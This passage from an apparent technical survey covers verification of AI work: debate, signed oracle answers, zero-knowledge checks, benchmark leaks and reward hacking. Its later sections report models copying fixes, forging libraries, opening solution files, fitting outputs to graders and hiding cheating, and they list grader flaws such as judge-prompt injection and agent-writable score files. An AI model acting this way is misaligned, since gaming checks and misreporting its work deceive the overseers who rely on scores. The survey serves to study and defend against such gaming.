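Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that guesses a digit from six pixels and is right for 59.4% of random six-pixel views. The procedure D queried it on many such views of one image and checked whether most of the guesses were a given digit. At the largest size, D made about 67 million queries. The verifier made a median of about 76 queries across all sizes, with at most a 2^−40 chance of accepting a false result. This was a very favourable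 case, because by the formula above, so few queries are enough only if a cheat has to falsify roughly 30% of the answers.

The savings in time were smaller. At the largest size, the verifier took about an eighth of the time needed to run D directly, but below about seven million queries, running D directly was faster. The generator took about 60 times as long as D. These running times would matter less if each query meant paying an expert.

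#### Debate

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI models defend opposite conclusions in front of the verifier. For the contract, an opponent would read the generator's record and point to the false answer, and the verifier would ask the lawyer about that passage alone. The computation doesn't have to be robust. As an access rule, debate gives the opponent the full record and its own access to the oracle, while the verifier needs to see only the disputed point.

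The result then depends on the opponent. Chen and colleagues list the assumptions: both models have a reason to argue, they are equally able, and one of them tells the truth. An opponent that colludes with the generator, or simply misses the false answer, leaves the verifier with its 4.4% chance. Even a willing opponent may struggle, because a dishonest debater can build an argument whose flaw is very hard to find. A newer variant, prover-estimator debate, is designed to avoid such arguments. However, its completeness proof assumes a prover that can estimate probabilities accurately, a limitation that UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists as an open problem.

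#### Signed answers

The oracle can also sign its answers. When the generator submits a question q, a signed oracle returns the answer a with a digital signature σ on the pair (q, a). Anyone with the oracle's public key can check the signature, and nobody without the secret key can forge one. Because the signature covers the question too, the generator cannot reuse an "acceptable" signed for one passage on another.

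The verifier no longer needs to ask the lawyer anything. The computation also need not be robust, because even one altered answer would lack a valid signature. Goldwasser and Kalai compress the signed record into a short proof that users and auditors can check even after the original source goes offline.

In exchange, the verifier has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to protect the key. The signer could be the lawyer, a laboratory or, where the oracle is a database or a model, trusted hardware. The signer should also reuse its first answer when a question is repeated, or the generator could keep asking until it got a favorable answer.

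### Keeping the data from the verifier

In all of these protocols the verifier may see the contract. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) consider the case where the material is confidential. In one of their examples, an AI system reads an employee's medical records and concludes that the employee is fit to work at heights. The employer wants to know that the conclusion is sound but should not receive the records, and checking it takes a physician's judgment about them. In the other, an AI system designs a drug molecule, and a prospective business partner wants evidence that the molecule has the claimed properties. Confirming them takes a laboratory test, or assay, on a physical sample, but anyone with a sample can work out the molecule's structure, which is the trade secret.

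Theorists call the confidential data the witness, w. The claim becomes "there is a w such that D^f(x, w) = 1", where x is the published conclusion. x must also identify the employee or the molecule, because otherwise any healthy person's records would support the claim.

A protocol is zero knowledge if the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. More precisely, a program without the witness w could produce a near-perfect imitation of everything the verifier sees. Witness hiding is a weaker requirement that lets the verifier learn something about the data, as long as it cannot recover a complete witness, either w or another that would pass the same check.

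Since the 1980s, cryptographers have known how to give zero-knowledge proofs of any statement that a computer can check efficiently given the witness. In October 2026, Chiesa and colleagues proved that this does not extend to computations with an oracle. For some of these computations, even witness hiding is impossible, and it remains impossible if the verifier is allowed to run for much longer than D.

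#### The table of bits

The proof uses a table of random bits with 2^m rows and m columns. For m = 20, the table has about a million rows of 20 bits. Each row has a label, and the oracle takes a label and a column number and returns the bit at that position. The claim is that some row contains only zeros, and the witness is that row's label. In the drug example, a row is a molecule, a column is a laboratory test and a zero is a pass.

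A verifier who knows the label can confirm the claim with 20 queries, but one who doesn't has to search for an all-zero row. Any given row has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being all zeros, and the search becomes infeasible for larger m.

Suppose row w is all zeros. An honest generator that knows w sends its messages, and by completeness the verifier accepts. Now suppose the table has no all-zero row, which happens about 37% of the time. A cheating generator picks a row w at random, treats its bits as all zero, and otherwise computes its messages as the honest generator would. By soundness, the verifier must reject.

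The real and pretended tables differ only in row w. A verifier that never queries that row receives the same messages and oracle answers in both cases, so it cannot accept in one and reject in the other. To tell them apart, it must query row w, which requires knowing the row's secret label. If the protocol wrongly rejects and wrongly accepts at most 1% of the time each, the bound implies that someone who reads the verifier's records can recover a valid witness at least about 35% of the time.

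This result applies to debate too. If both debaters receive the confidential data, a dishonest one can pass it to the verifier. If only the generator receives it, the opponent and the verifier can pool what they see, which puts them in the same position as the single verifier in the proof. Robustness doesn't solve the problem either, because it reduces the number of questions without changing what they contain. Even a single spot check on whether a particular molecule binds to its target reveals the molecule.

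The theorem shows only that some computations have no private check. If D queries the oracle only about public information, the verifier can make those queries itself. The rest is an ordinary computation, for which zero-knowledge proofs exist.

#### Privacy with a signer

When answers are signed, the verifier can confirm them without submitting the questions, so the impossibility proof no longer applies. The check would be sound if the generator sent its signed record, but the record contains the questions and would therefore reveal the molecule. Chiesa and colleagues instead have the generator keep the record and prove in zero knowledge that every signature in it is valid and that D accepts when run on w with the recorded answers. Checking these properties requires no oracle, so the established methods apply.

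The construction works for every oracle-aided computation. It assumes only collision-resistant hash functions, for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. The verifier contacts the oracle once, to fetch the public key. In the drug example, the resulting access rule looks like this:

| Party | Sees | What others must trust it to do |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | The molecule, the signed assay results | Nothing, as far as the partner is concerned |
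| Laboratory | The molecule, the results, the signing key | Sign only genuine results; keep the key and the molecule secret |
| Business partner | The claimed properties, the public key, the proof | Nothing |

The laboratory still learns the molecule, just as the physician learns whatever the questions reveal about the employee. The arrangement is useful when the drug company already trusts the laboratory with its secrets and the partner trusts it to report honestly. Chiesa and colleagues kept the construction simple to show that one is possible, and they suggest using newer proof systems to make it efficient.

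### Oracles that err or disagree

All these theorems treat the oracle as a fixed function whose answers are true by definition. If the physician misjudges the records and signs the result, every check succeeds even though the employee may be unfit to work at heights. Likewise, the faulty reference program that Liang and colleagues found in their study of contest problems could have signed all its answers, including the wrong ones.

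Real oracles are not random either. Similar molecules often behave alike, so the result about the table of bits does not rule out a private check for a particular assay, though it does not supply one. Structure in the oracle can reduce the number of queries a check needs. Chen and colleagues show that one query is enough when the oracle is a polynomial of low degree, and any database can be converted into that form. But the conversion needs every entry in advance, and no complete table exists when the oracle is a lawyer's opinion.

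Human error also weakens the spot checks. Suppose a lawyer who sees a passage twice gives a different answer 5% of the time, and the verifier rejects at the first mismatch. An honest generator would then pass 44 checks only about 10% of the time. Mistakes can also help a dishonest generator. If mistakes already account for 6 points of a 10% margin, the generator has to falsify only another 4%, and 44 checks catch it about 83% of the time instead of 99%.

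*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies how an auditor can check a model owner's claim about a rate, such as the claim that 95% of the model's outputs are harmless. The number of outputs the auditor must evaluate depends on the gap, g, between the error in the claimed rate that it must tolerate and the error it must catch. An auditor working alone has to evaluate on the order of 1/g² outputs. With the owner's help, the auditor evaluates about 1/g and the owner evaluates the rest. For a gap of one percentage point, that is roughly 100 evaluations for the auditor instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors. In the simplest version, the owner labels all the sampled outputs, and the auditor checks the average and re-evaluates a few of the outputs to look for disagreements with the owner's labels.

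The number of inputs the auditor must collect depends on its access to their source. With black-box access, it receives fresh inputs, such as recorded conversations with users, and cannot control how they arise. Couteau and colleagues proved that it still needs about 10,000 inputs in this case, unless the rate is close to 0 or 100%. With gray-box access, both sides can run the same program, which generates an input from a random seed, and the auditor needs only about 100 inputs. Neither side should be able to steer the choice of seed, so they might take it from a lottery draw. The owner must finish the model before the draw. However, gray-box access normally means synthetic inputs, and a model may do better on those than with real users.

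The auditor's raters and the owner's may also label the same output differently. Couteau and colleagues allow them to disagree completely on a fraction ρ of inputs and by at most γ on the others, so the average disagreement is at most κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ. When their protocol finds a mismatch, it rejects with probability equal to the mismatch's size rather than automatically, so an honest owner is penalised only for ordinary disagreement between raters.

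This works only if the gap g is larger than 2κ. With pass-or-fail labels and raters who disagree on 3% of outputs, the gap has to exceed 6 percentage points. At a gap of 10 points, this disagreement raises the number of evaluations needed from about 10 to about 60 for the auditor and from about 100 to about 600 for the owner, ignoring constants. At a gap of 5 points, the protocol gives no guarantee unless the raters agree more often, however many outputs the two sides evaluate.

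## Leaks of tests, answers and grading code to the generator

The cryptographers' proofs assume that a generator receives only what the protocol sends it, but a coding agent works on a computer where the hidden tests may be in a folder it can read. Wang and colleagues reviewed past cases of reward hacking on agent benchmarks and sorted the flaws that allowed them into eight classes. They then built BenchJack, a tool that searches a benchmark for these flaws and tries to exploit them.

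### Eight classes of flaw

The table gives one example of each class from the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited. Six classes are access failures, which allow an access leak. The other two are weak scoring, in which the agent submits a wrong answer in the permitted way and the grader accepts it.

| Flaw | Example | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Shared environment | SWE-bench Verified runs the agent's patch and the tests in one container, an isolated environment with its own files | Access failure |
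| Reachable answers | NetArena, on network management, had the answers to 5,000 of its 5,030 tasks in its public code repository | Access failure |
| Grader executes the agent's content | AgentBench, on a mix of tasks, ran some submitted answers as Python code | Access failure |
| Instructions smuggled to an LLM judge | WebArena, on web browsing, pasted the agent's answer into the judge's prompt without marking where it began and ended | Access failure |
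| Weak string matching | On many WebArena tasks, any answer that contained the right text passed, even a long list of guesses | Weak scoring |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | MLE-bench, on machine-learning competitions, did not count a run as failed if the submission crashed the grader | Weak scoring |
| Grader relies on the agent's output | FrontierSWE, on long coding projects, read the score from a file that the agent could write | Access failure |
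| Excessive permissions | AgentBench gave one of its programs administrator rights and control over the host machine's containers | Access failure |

Stricter access rules do not fix weak scoring. If a hidden ABS test checked only whether the output contained "ace", an interpreter that printed "abcdeface" would pass, even if the agent had seen nothing forbidden.

The most obvious leak occurs when the generator can access the answers. The generator can also influence the verifier if a grader executes or relies on the generator's output, or if a judge follows instructions hidden in it. A shared environment can allow both, since a generator that can write to the grader's folder can usually read it too. Excessive permissions rarely break a benchmark by themselves, but they make other flaws worse. In AgentBench, an answer that the grader ran as code could have taken over the host machine.

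Wang and colleagues also turned the classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. Some concern access, such as whether the grader runs outside the agent's container. One of the easiest scoring checks is to run an agent that submits nothing and see whether it scores above zero on any task. For every input the scorer reads, the reviewer should ask, "what if the agent controlled this?"

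### The BenchJack audit

BenchJack directs a coding agent through three stages. The agent first maps every point where the grader handles data that a tested model controls, then checks the code for the eight flaws. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs it and revises it to raise the score. Wang and colleagues made the score the target because anyone can check it by running the exploit, while a list of suspected flaws is hard to verify.

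An audit of ten benchmarks found exploits that scored close to perfect on nine of them without solving a single task. On the tenth, AgentBench, the exploit worked only on the 300 database tasks out of 903. On six of the ten, a main cause was that the agent and the grader shared an environment, or that the grader relied on output the agent could alter. Repairs were often only temporary. A round of patches cut the success rate of new exploits by more than half on only four benchmarks.

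BenchJack also reported 219 separate flaws. This count is less reliable than the exploits, because an AI agent compiled the list and most entries were never required to work in practice. It is also a poor measure of how easy a benchmark is to cheat, because most flaws affected either a single task or every task, and one flaw that affects every task can do more damage than dozens of smaller ones.

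Wang and colleagues set rules for exploits to distinguish reward hacking by a model from cheating by the person running the benchmark. An exploit must start the benchmark in the official way, using the benchmark's own agent software or something equally basic, and must not change any code, including the grader, before the run begins. During the run, it may use only information that a model could see and actions that a model could take. It may not depend on memorised answers, downloaded files or a mistake by the person running the benchmark.

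### What models have done

The rules limit what an exploit may do, but BenchJack can study all of the benchmark's code before writing one, and it is instructed to maximise the score without doing the tasks. An ordinary agent is trying to fix a bug, and it may never notice a flaw in the benchmark, or may notice it and leave it alone. The audit therefore measures how well benchmarks resist cheating. Measuring how often models cheat requires evidence from ordinary runs.

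In an older example, IQuest-Coder-V1 copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the commit history, the record of saved changes that comes with a code repository. Its reported score was 81.4%. If it would have failed all of those tasks without copying, its true score was about 61%, but the real figure was probably higher because the model might have solved some of them by itself.

Accounts differ on which models produced METR's 2025 figure of reward hacking in 30% or more of runs. Wang and colleagues attribute it to o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to o3 alone, on a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench. In some of these runs, the models went well beyond copying by inspecting the program while it was running and replacing parts of its code.

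In June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* describes the model exploiting bugs in the test environment, extracting hidden solutions and then trying to hide what it had done.

The cheating also made the model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports an estimate of 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The higher estimate is beyond the range where METR trusts its test.

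#### Copied fixes

The most detailed evidence from 2026 concerns agents that look up an existing fix. Many coding benchmarks use bugs that the developers of a public project fixed long ago, so the answer is often online. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had an AI auditor read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks. The auditor did not know which runs had passed. It found that the model had copied the accepted fix almost word for word from the web in 57% of the runs and had taken it from the commit history in 9%. In a few cases the tests themselves leaked. One agent obtained the hidden test files and wrote the expected error message into its code.

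The model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs. When Jain removed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell only from 87.1% to 73.0%. It would have fallen to about 32% if the model had been unable to solve any of the tasks on which it retrieved the fix, so the model could apparently solve most of them without looking up the answer.

Jain works for Cursor, which sells a coding agent and has an interest in how rival models look. But Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, lost even more, falling from 74.7% to 54.0%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that it still solved 237 of them after the researchers blocked GitHub. Copying thus inflates a score by less than the number of copied answers suggests, although a copied pass is not evidence of ability.

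The leak that IQuest-Coder-V1 used also remained in related benchmarks. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that containers for SWE-bench Multilingual still held later commits, including the fixes, because the code meant to remove them worked only on Python projects. After these commits were properly removed, none of eight models scored higher, and Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8 points. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) found that a similar leak in SWE-bench Pro's public containers raised the affected models' scores by up to 6.9%.

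A model can also find such a leak during training. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin) describes a training run at the AI company Poolside. Over one weekend, its Laguna M.1 model's score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20% to about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard. The leak was the commit history, which had been left in the containers. The team grew suspicious because the jump was sudden and did not appear on other benchmarks, so a leak that raised the score by only two points might have gone unnoticed.

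#### Altering the environment

In nearly all these cases, the agent could reach the answers, whereas BenchJack relied most on shared environments and on graders that trusted the agent's output. Ordinary agents seem to exploit those flaws less often, but some do. When Dan and colleagues blocked the network, some agents that could not download a software library made a fake version outside their patch. Gemini 3.8 Flash did something similar on three tasks, and Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight model Inkling each forged a library version. Patches that relied on the fakes passed in the agent's own container but failed when the researchers graded them in a clean one.

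### Searching without a leak

Many agents look for the answer even when it isn't available. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gave nine models 20 tasks from Linux and two other large projects, with the later commits removed and the network blocked. Nearly every model still searched for the answer. The models typically tried to solve the task first, turned to the commit history when they got stuck, and then searched the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. No model did this on two of the tasks, both of which look easy. One was to correct an email address in a copyright notice.

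Gui believes that models learned this habit in training environments that leaked answers. Poolside's experience makes that plausible, but Gui did not test it. Some of the behaviour may be innocent, because Gui's categories include listing installed software, which an engineer might do for ordinary reasons.

Claude Opus 4.8 hardly searched. Gui flagged one action and considered it reasonable for the task. Gui's conclusion that recent Claude models have got over the problem is too optimistic, given what Jain found with the same model. A clean record in one set-up is weak evidence about another. Gui's agents could only read files and propose a plan, while Jain's could edit code and use the web, where Opus found most of its fixes. Jain also found that models tried to cheat more often when told to keep working without stopping.

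Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, varied network access and instructions separately. They tested three open-weight models on SWE-bench Multilingual and on DeepSWE, the source of the ABS task, and had three LLM judges read every run. The strict prompt told the agent to work out its own solution and not to use published fixes, later commits or remembered code. The ranges below cover the three models.

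| Benchmark | Network | Prompt | Runs with an attempted shortcut | Runs that passed with a shortcut's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Open | Standard | 61–90% | 36–72% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Blocked | Standard | 59–91% | 15–26% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Open | Strict | 10–14% | 3–6% |
| DeepSWE | Open | Standard | 56–89% | 3–8% |
| DeepSWE | Blocked | Standard | 57–87% | 0–8% |
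| DeepSWE | Open | Strict | 3–8% | 0–1% |

Blocking the network made shortcuts on SWE-bench Multilingual much less successful, but the agents tried them about as often. The strict prompt greatly reduced the number of attempts. On DeepSWE, attempts were common but seldom succeeded, probably because its tasks are original and have no published fix to copy.

The attempt rates are high partly because Ludwig and colleagues count code that a model writes from its memory of the original project. Their judges agreed with human reviewers on 88% of attempts, though both could miss a model that silently reproduces a remembered fix. Even so, the effect of the prompt is too large to dismiss. The developer of the ABS check should tell the agent what is off limits and also block access to it, because a few agents will try anyway.

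The evidence is mixed on whether newer models cheat more. Jain thinks they do, because closing the leaks on SWE-bench Pro lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by less than a point and Opus 4.8's by about 14. But Dan and colleagues found that the later Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs with the network open, which fits Cawley's report that the newest models cheat less. Studies also count cheating differently, which makes them harder to compare. UK AISI, which also uses an LLM to read its runs, treats its counts as lower bounds because the LLM may miss some cases.

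### Harmless permissions that combine

Wang and colleagues found that permissions that leak nothing on their own can together expose a test's answers. MLE-bench, which tests agents on past competitions from the website Kaggle, kept the correct answers in a folder that the agent could not open. But the agent could read the script that split each competition's data into a training set and a test set. The script made the same split every time, the original data was public, and the agent had internet access, so it could rebuild the test set with its answers. This exploit got a perfect score on 74 of 75 competitions.

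This exploit seems to conflict with BenchJack's rule against downloading files, so it is weaker evidence of reward hacking than the other exploits. It is still an access leak, because nothing in the benchmark's set-up prevented the download. An auditor who checked only whether the agent could open the answer folder would have missed it.

The ABS check could have a similar problem. Suppose the agent is allowed to install packages from the internet, and a later public release of ABS already includes the new feature. The agent could use this routine-looking permission to get the release, which is outside the developer's control. The developer has to consider both which files the agent can open and what it could work out from everything it can reach.

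### Planted shortcuts

Most of these studies rely on an LLM to recognise cheating in the record of a run. Roth and colleagues instead planted shortcuts whose use an ordinary program can detect. They had the model play text games such as Wordle and gave it a small simulated file system to explore. One file might contain the secret word, and the program records whether the model opens it.

They tested 12 models on 21 games, in runs of three games each. On average, the models took a shortcut in 17.2% of runs, from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The type of shortcut made a large difference:

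| Planted shortcut | Average share of runs in which models took it |
|---|---|
| A bug in the game's code, which the model can read | 34.8% |
| A file with the opponent's instructions | 17.5% |
| A file with the solution | 12.7% |
| A file that can change the opponent's instructions | 3.8% |

Models exploited the bug in the grading code most often. In Wordle, for example, the code accepted words that were too short and filled in the missing letters correctly. Only five games had such a bug, so each model's rate comes from about 25 runs. Still, the result qualifies the view of Houlamy and colleagues that grading code can safely be public while the expected answers stay secret. That is true only if the code has no bug that lets wrong answers through.

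In separate tests with five models, shortcuts generally became more common as the games got harder, which fits Gui's finding that difficult tasks led to more searches. Forbidding the shortcuts made them less common but did not stop them. Threats had little effect, and Claude and Gemini models took fewer shortcuts under pressure, which Roth and colleagues did not expect.

Three models also played ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of the earlier games. The models often needed several games to discover the solution file, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. A test that ends after one game could therefore miss a model that would cheat throughout a longer job.

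The program cannot determine why a model opened a file. The instructions did not forbid looking around, and the model may have been curious. Shao and colleagues' scale treats opening a solution file without using it as only passive exposure to the leak, but Roth and colleagues count it as a hack. Repeated use is harder to excuse, and in some reasoning traces the models acknowledged the rules before breaking them. For the planted bug, the program flags only models that exploit it, but a weak player can do so by accident.

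## What verdicts and scores give away

Even with every route to the hidden files closed, the generator could still get information about them from the verdicts. If an ABS agent submits two patches that differ in one function and is told that only one passed, the verdicts reveal something about the tests. How much they reveal depends on how detailed they are and how many the agent receives.

### How much a score reveals

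Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 yes/no questions whose answers follow no pattern. The answer to a yes/no question with even odds carries one bit of information, so the answer key holds 1,000 bits. A pass/fail verdict on a whole submission carries at most 1 bit, and less if the result is predictable. If 99% of submissions fail, the average verdict carries only 0.08 bits. An exact accuracy score has 1,001 possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 1,001, or about 10 bits. Determining every answer therefore takes at least about 100 scores. Someone submitting random guesses would need more, because most of those submissions score near 50% and each score then carries only about 6 bits.

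A generator can get a misleading score long before it has recovered the answer key. The scores of random guesses have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and the best of 1,000 such submissions will typically score about 55%. That submission would score 50% on new questions, so a developer who reports only the best score overstates the generator's accuracy by about five points.

Feedback also lets the generator combine its guesses. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) consider a generator that submits random answers, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. With 1,000 submissions, the vote would get about 71% of the hidden questions right but still only 50% of new ones. For k submissions and n questions, this false gain grows roughly as √(k/n) until it nears its maximum.

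Better isolation does not stop scores from revealing information about a test. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell, 2018) proposes a cryptographic method that computes a model's score without showing the model to the tester or the test to the developer. The paper points out that a developer could still learn about the test by comparing enough models with their scores.

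### Limiting what each answer reveals

A counting argument shows why coarse feedback is safer. If a developer fixes a submission in advance and the 1,000 questions are a random sample, the chance that its score is more than 10 points off its true accuracy is at most about 4 in a billion. After 20 pass/fail verdicts, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible histories of feedback, and each leads to one next submission. The chance that the next score is off by more than 10 points is therefore at most about a million times higher, or about 0.4%. Twenty exact scores allow up to about 2²⁰⁰ histories, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

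*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses this argument and a second one from differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single data point affects an answer much. Its reusable holdout protects test data that developers consult repeatedly. For each proposed model, a program compares the result on the training data, which the developer already has, with the result on the holdout. If the two are close, the developer learns only that they are close. If they differ, the developer gets a figure with random noise added.

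Most honest queries therefore use up very little of the holdout. With n items, the method can answer a number of queries exponential in n if the number of overfitted queries (those that do well on the training data but not in general) grows no faster than n².

The Ladder is simpler and suits a public leaderboard. It shows a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a best score of 70% and a margin of one point, a submission that gets 70.6% leaves the display at 70%, as would one that gets 40%. A submission that gets 71.4% raises it to 71% after rounding. The display can change at most about 100 times, however many submissions arrive, which keeps the number of possible score histories small enough for the counting argument to work.

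Blum and Hardt proved that, after k submissions on a test of n questions, the displayed score stays within about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true accuracy of the best submission so far. On 1,000 questions, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 raises this bound by about 14%, while the error under ordinary scoring can grow tenfold. But with 1,000 submissions the bound is about 24 percentage points, ignoring constants, so it is of little use for a small test.

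The Ladder did better in practice. In a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, a version that sets its own margin had only a small bias, while ordinary scoring was badly wrong. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest, it produced almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard. That contest had little overfitting, so the result shows that the Ladder did little harm there, but not that the contest needed it.

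The protection weakens if one participant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Copies of an agent that share notes would pose the same problem if each had its own Ladder.

Reporting several scores weakens it too. One model may be best at mathematics, another at law and a third on some average of the two, so many more submissions count as a new best. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) proved that the number of test items needed for k submissions grows as log k if the number of criteria is fixed, but as √k once there are about log k criteria. For a million submissions, log k is about 14 and √k is 1,000.

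Allouah and Duchi also attacked recorded results from four language-model benchmarks. Each submission randomly assigned each question to one of two existing models, and a final submission combined the assignments that the feedback had favoured. When the leaderboard released only new record totals, the final submission came first on the test but not on fresh questions in 48.5% of trials. When it released scores for each task, the share rose to 95.2%, even though it withheld any submission that an earlier one had matched or beaten on every task. The attack used up to 32,768 submissions. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

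### Agents that submit repeatedly

Human researchers have reused tests for years with less damage than the theory allows. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who react only to clear improvements are in effect using the Ladder algorithm. But an AI agent can submit hundreds of times a day and read every digit of each response.

*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance, gives agents at least 12 hours per task and grades their work in a separate container that they cannot open. During development, the team found a fluid-dynamics task in which the grader returned the error on each hidden case. Over more than 400 submissions, an agent worked out the hidden values and then scored a perfect 1.000 with a lookup table. The best submission that used a physics model scored 0.165. On a task based on the game NetHack, an agent's best score in 311 submissions was 1,501, and its average was 484. The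 team revised or removed the affected tasks it found.

An agent can also tune otherwise legitimate work to the hidden test. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent, built on the model GLM-5.2, that trained ordinary classifiers, then called the grader 128 times and kept the decision thresholds that scored best. This tuning produced much of the agent's reported lead over earlier methods, yet the judge marked the run as valid.

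A single piece of feedback can sometimes reveal enough for an agent to fit its output to the answer. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Terminal-Bench 2.1 task in which the agent had to examine an image and compute a hash, and already had the first six characters of the correct answer. The agent put an invented constant into the calculation and got a result that began with those six characters. Nothing in the task justified the constant, so Luo and colleagues concluded that the agent had fitted its output to the clue. The benchmark gave it full credit. If the hash was in the usual hexadecimal notation, six characters carry 24 bits, while 20 pass/fail verdicts carry at most 20, and an arbitrary constant would match all six characters about once in 17 million tries.

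Models can exploit a verifier's scores without being told to cheat. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three frontier models repeatedly rewrite programs for graphics chips and kept a new version only if it ran faster on a few test settings. Of the 53 programs that became at least 5% faster, 16 did not carry the gain over to a new setting. Two of the 16 were harmless because the hardware left no room for improvement. In one of the others, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for what it called "the benchmark case". The program ran eight times as fast as the original in the tested settings and 10% slower in the new one.

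The most reassuring evidence comes from *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), in which Claude agents developed machine-learning models on eight datasets. Some agents saw an exact score after each attempt, while others learned only whether they had beaten their previous best. The second group did as well or slightly better on all eight. On the five classification datasets, its scores differed from those on untouched data by at most 1.9 points. Agents that saw exact scores did not noticeably overfit either, even over several hundred attempts.

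The agents overfitted when the researchers gave them the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data.

These findings are consistent if the detail of the feedback and the size of the test matter more than the number of submissions. The agents in the reassuring study had a neutral prompt and received one number or one bit about at least 5,000 examples. EdgeBench's agent saw the error on every case, and Gallego's models saw the speed in each of a few settings. The hidden suite for an ABS patch is closer to the last two, since it would typically contain a few dozen expressions, and a list of failed cases would reveal a lot about them.

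### Training as millions of queries

A reinforcement learning run queries the verifier far more often than any of these agents. If it samples 16 answers to each of 500 prompts at every step, it receives 8 million verdicts over 1,000 steps. The developer cannot withhold the verdicts, because the model is supposed to learn the task from them. But the model can also learn which wrong answers the verifier accepts.

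Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), proved that no one can tell from the training record alone which accepted answers are wrong. They compare a world in which every answer the verifier accepts is correct with one in which some are wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so training produces the same record. A program that reads only this record cannot tell the two worlds apart, even if it has every output, verdict and update to the model.

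Even when we know that some accepted answers are wrong, we can't reliably identify them from the record. For any method that relies on the record and any accepted answer, there is a possible world in which the method mislabels that answer at least half the time. An automatic correction based on the record also cannot guarantee fewer wrong answers without reducing the number of correct ones.

Reading the outputs can still help despite the theorem, because a person who recognises a wrong answer brings knowledge that the verifier lacked. Moya and colleagues call this an audit. They tested auditing on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, that had to replace a series of digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two right and the earlier ones wrong. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers,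 but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% were correct. Checking all of them raised this only to 97.2%.

This was a favourable case for auditing. The audits were always right, and every prompt offered the same shortcut, so one detected error was strong evidence about the rest. Shortcuts that differ from task to task would probably need more checking.

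A better verifier also helps, as *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found for medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and an LLM judge decided which ones the answer met. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they counted the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met but that three frontier models all rejected.

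| Training judge | Medical: newly credited criteria that the panel rejected | Science: newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits overall as the other judge. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the weak judge's own scores kept rising. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, such as crediting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

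A strong judge could not make up for an incomplete rubric. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without it preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. For ABS, the equivalent would be a perfectly reliable judge whose list of requirements left out the need for existing programs to keep working.

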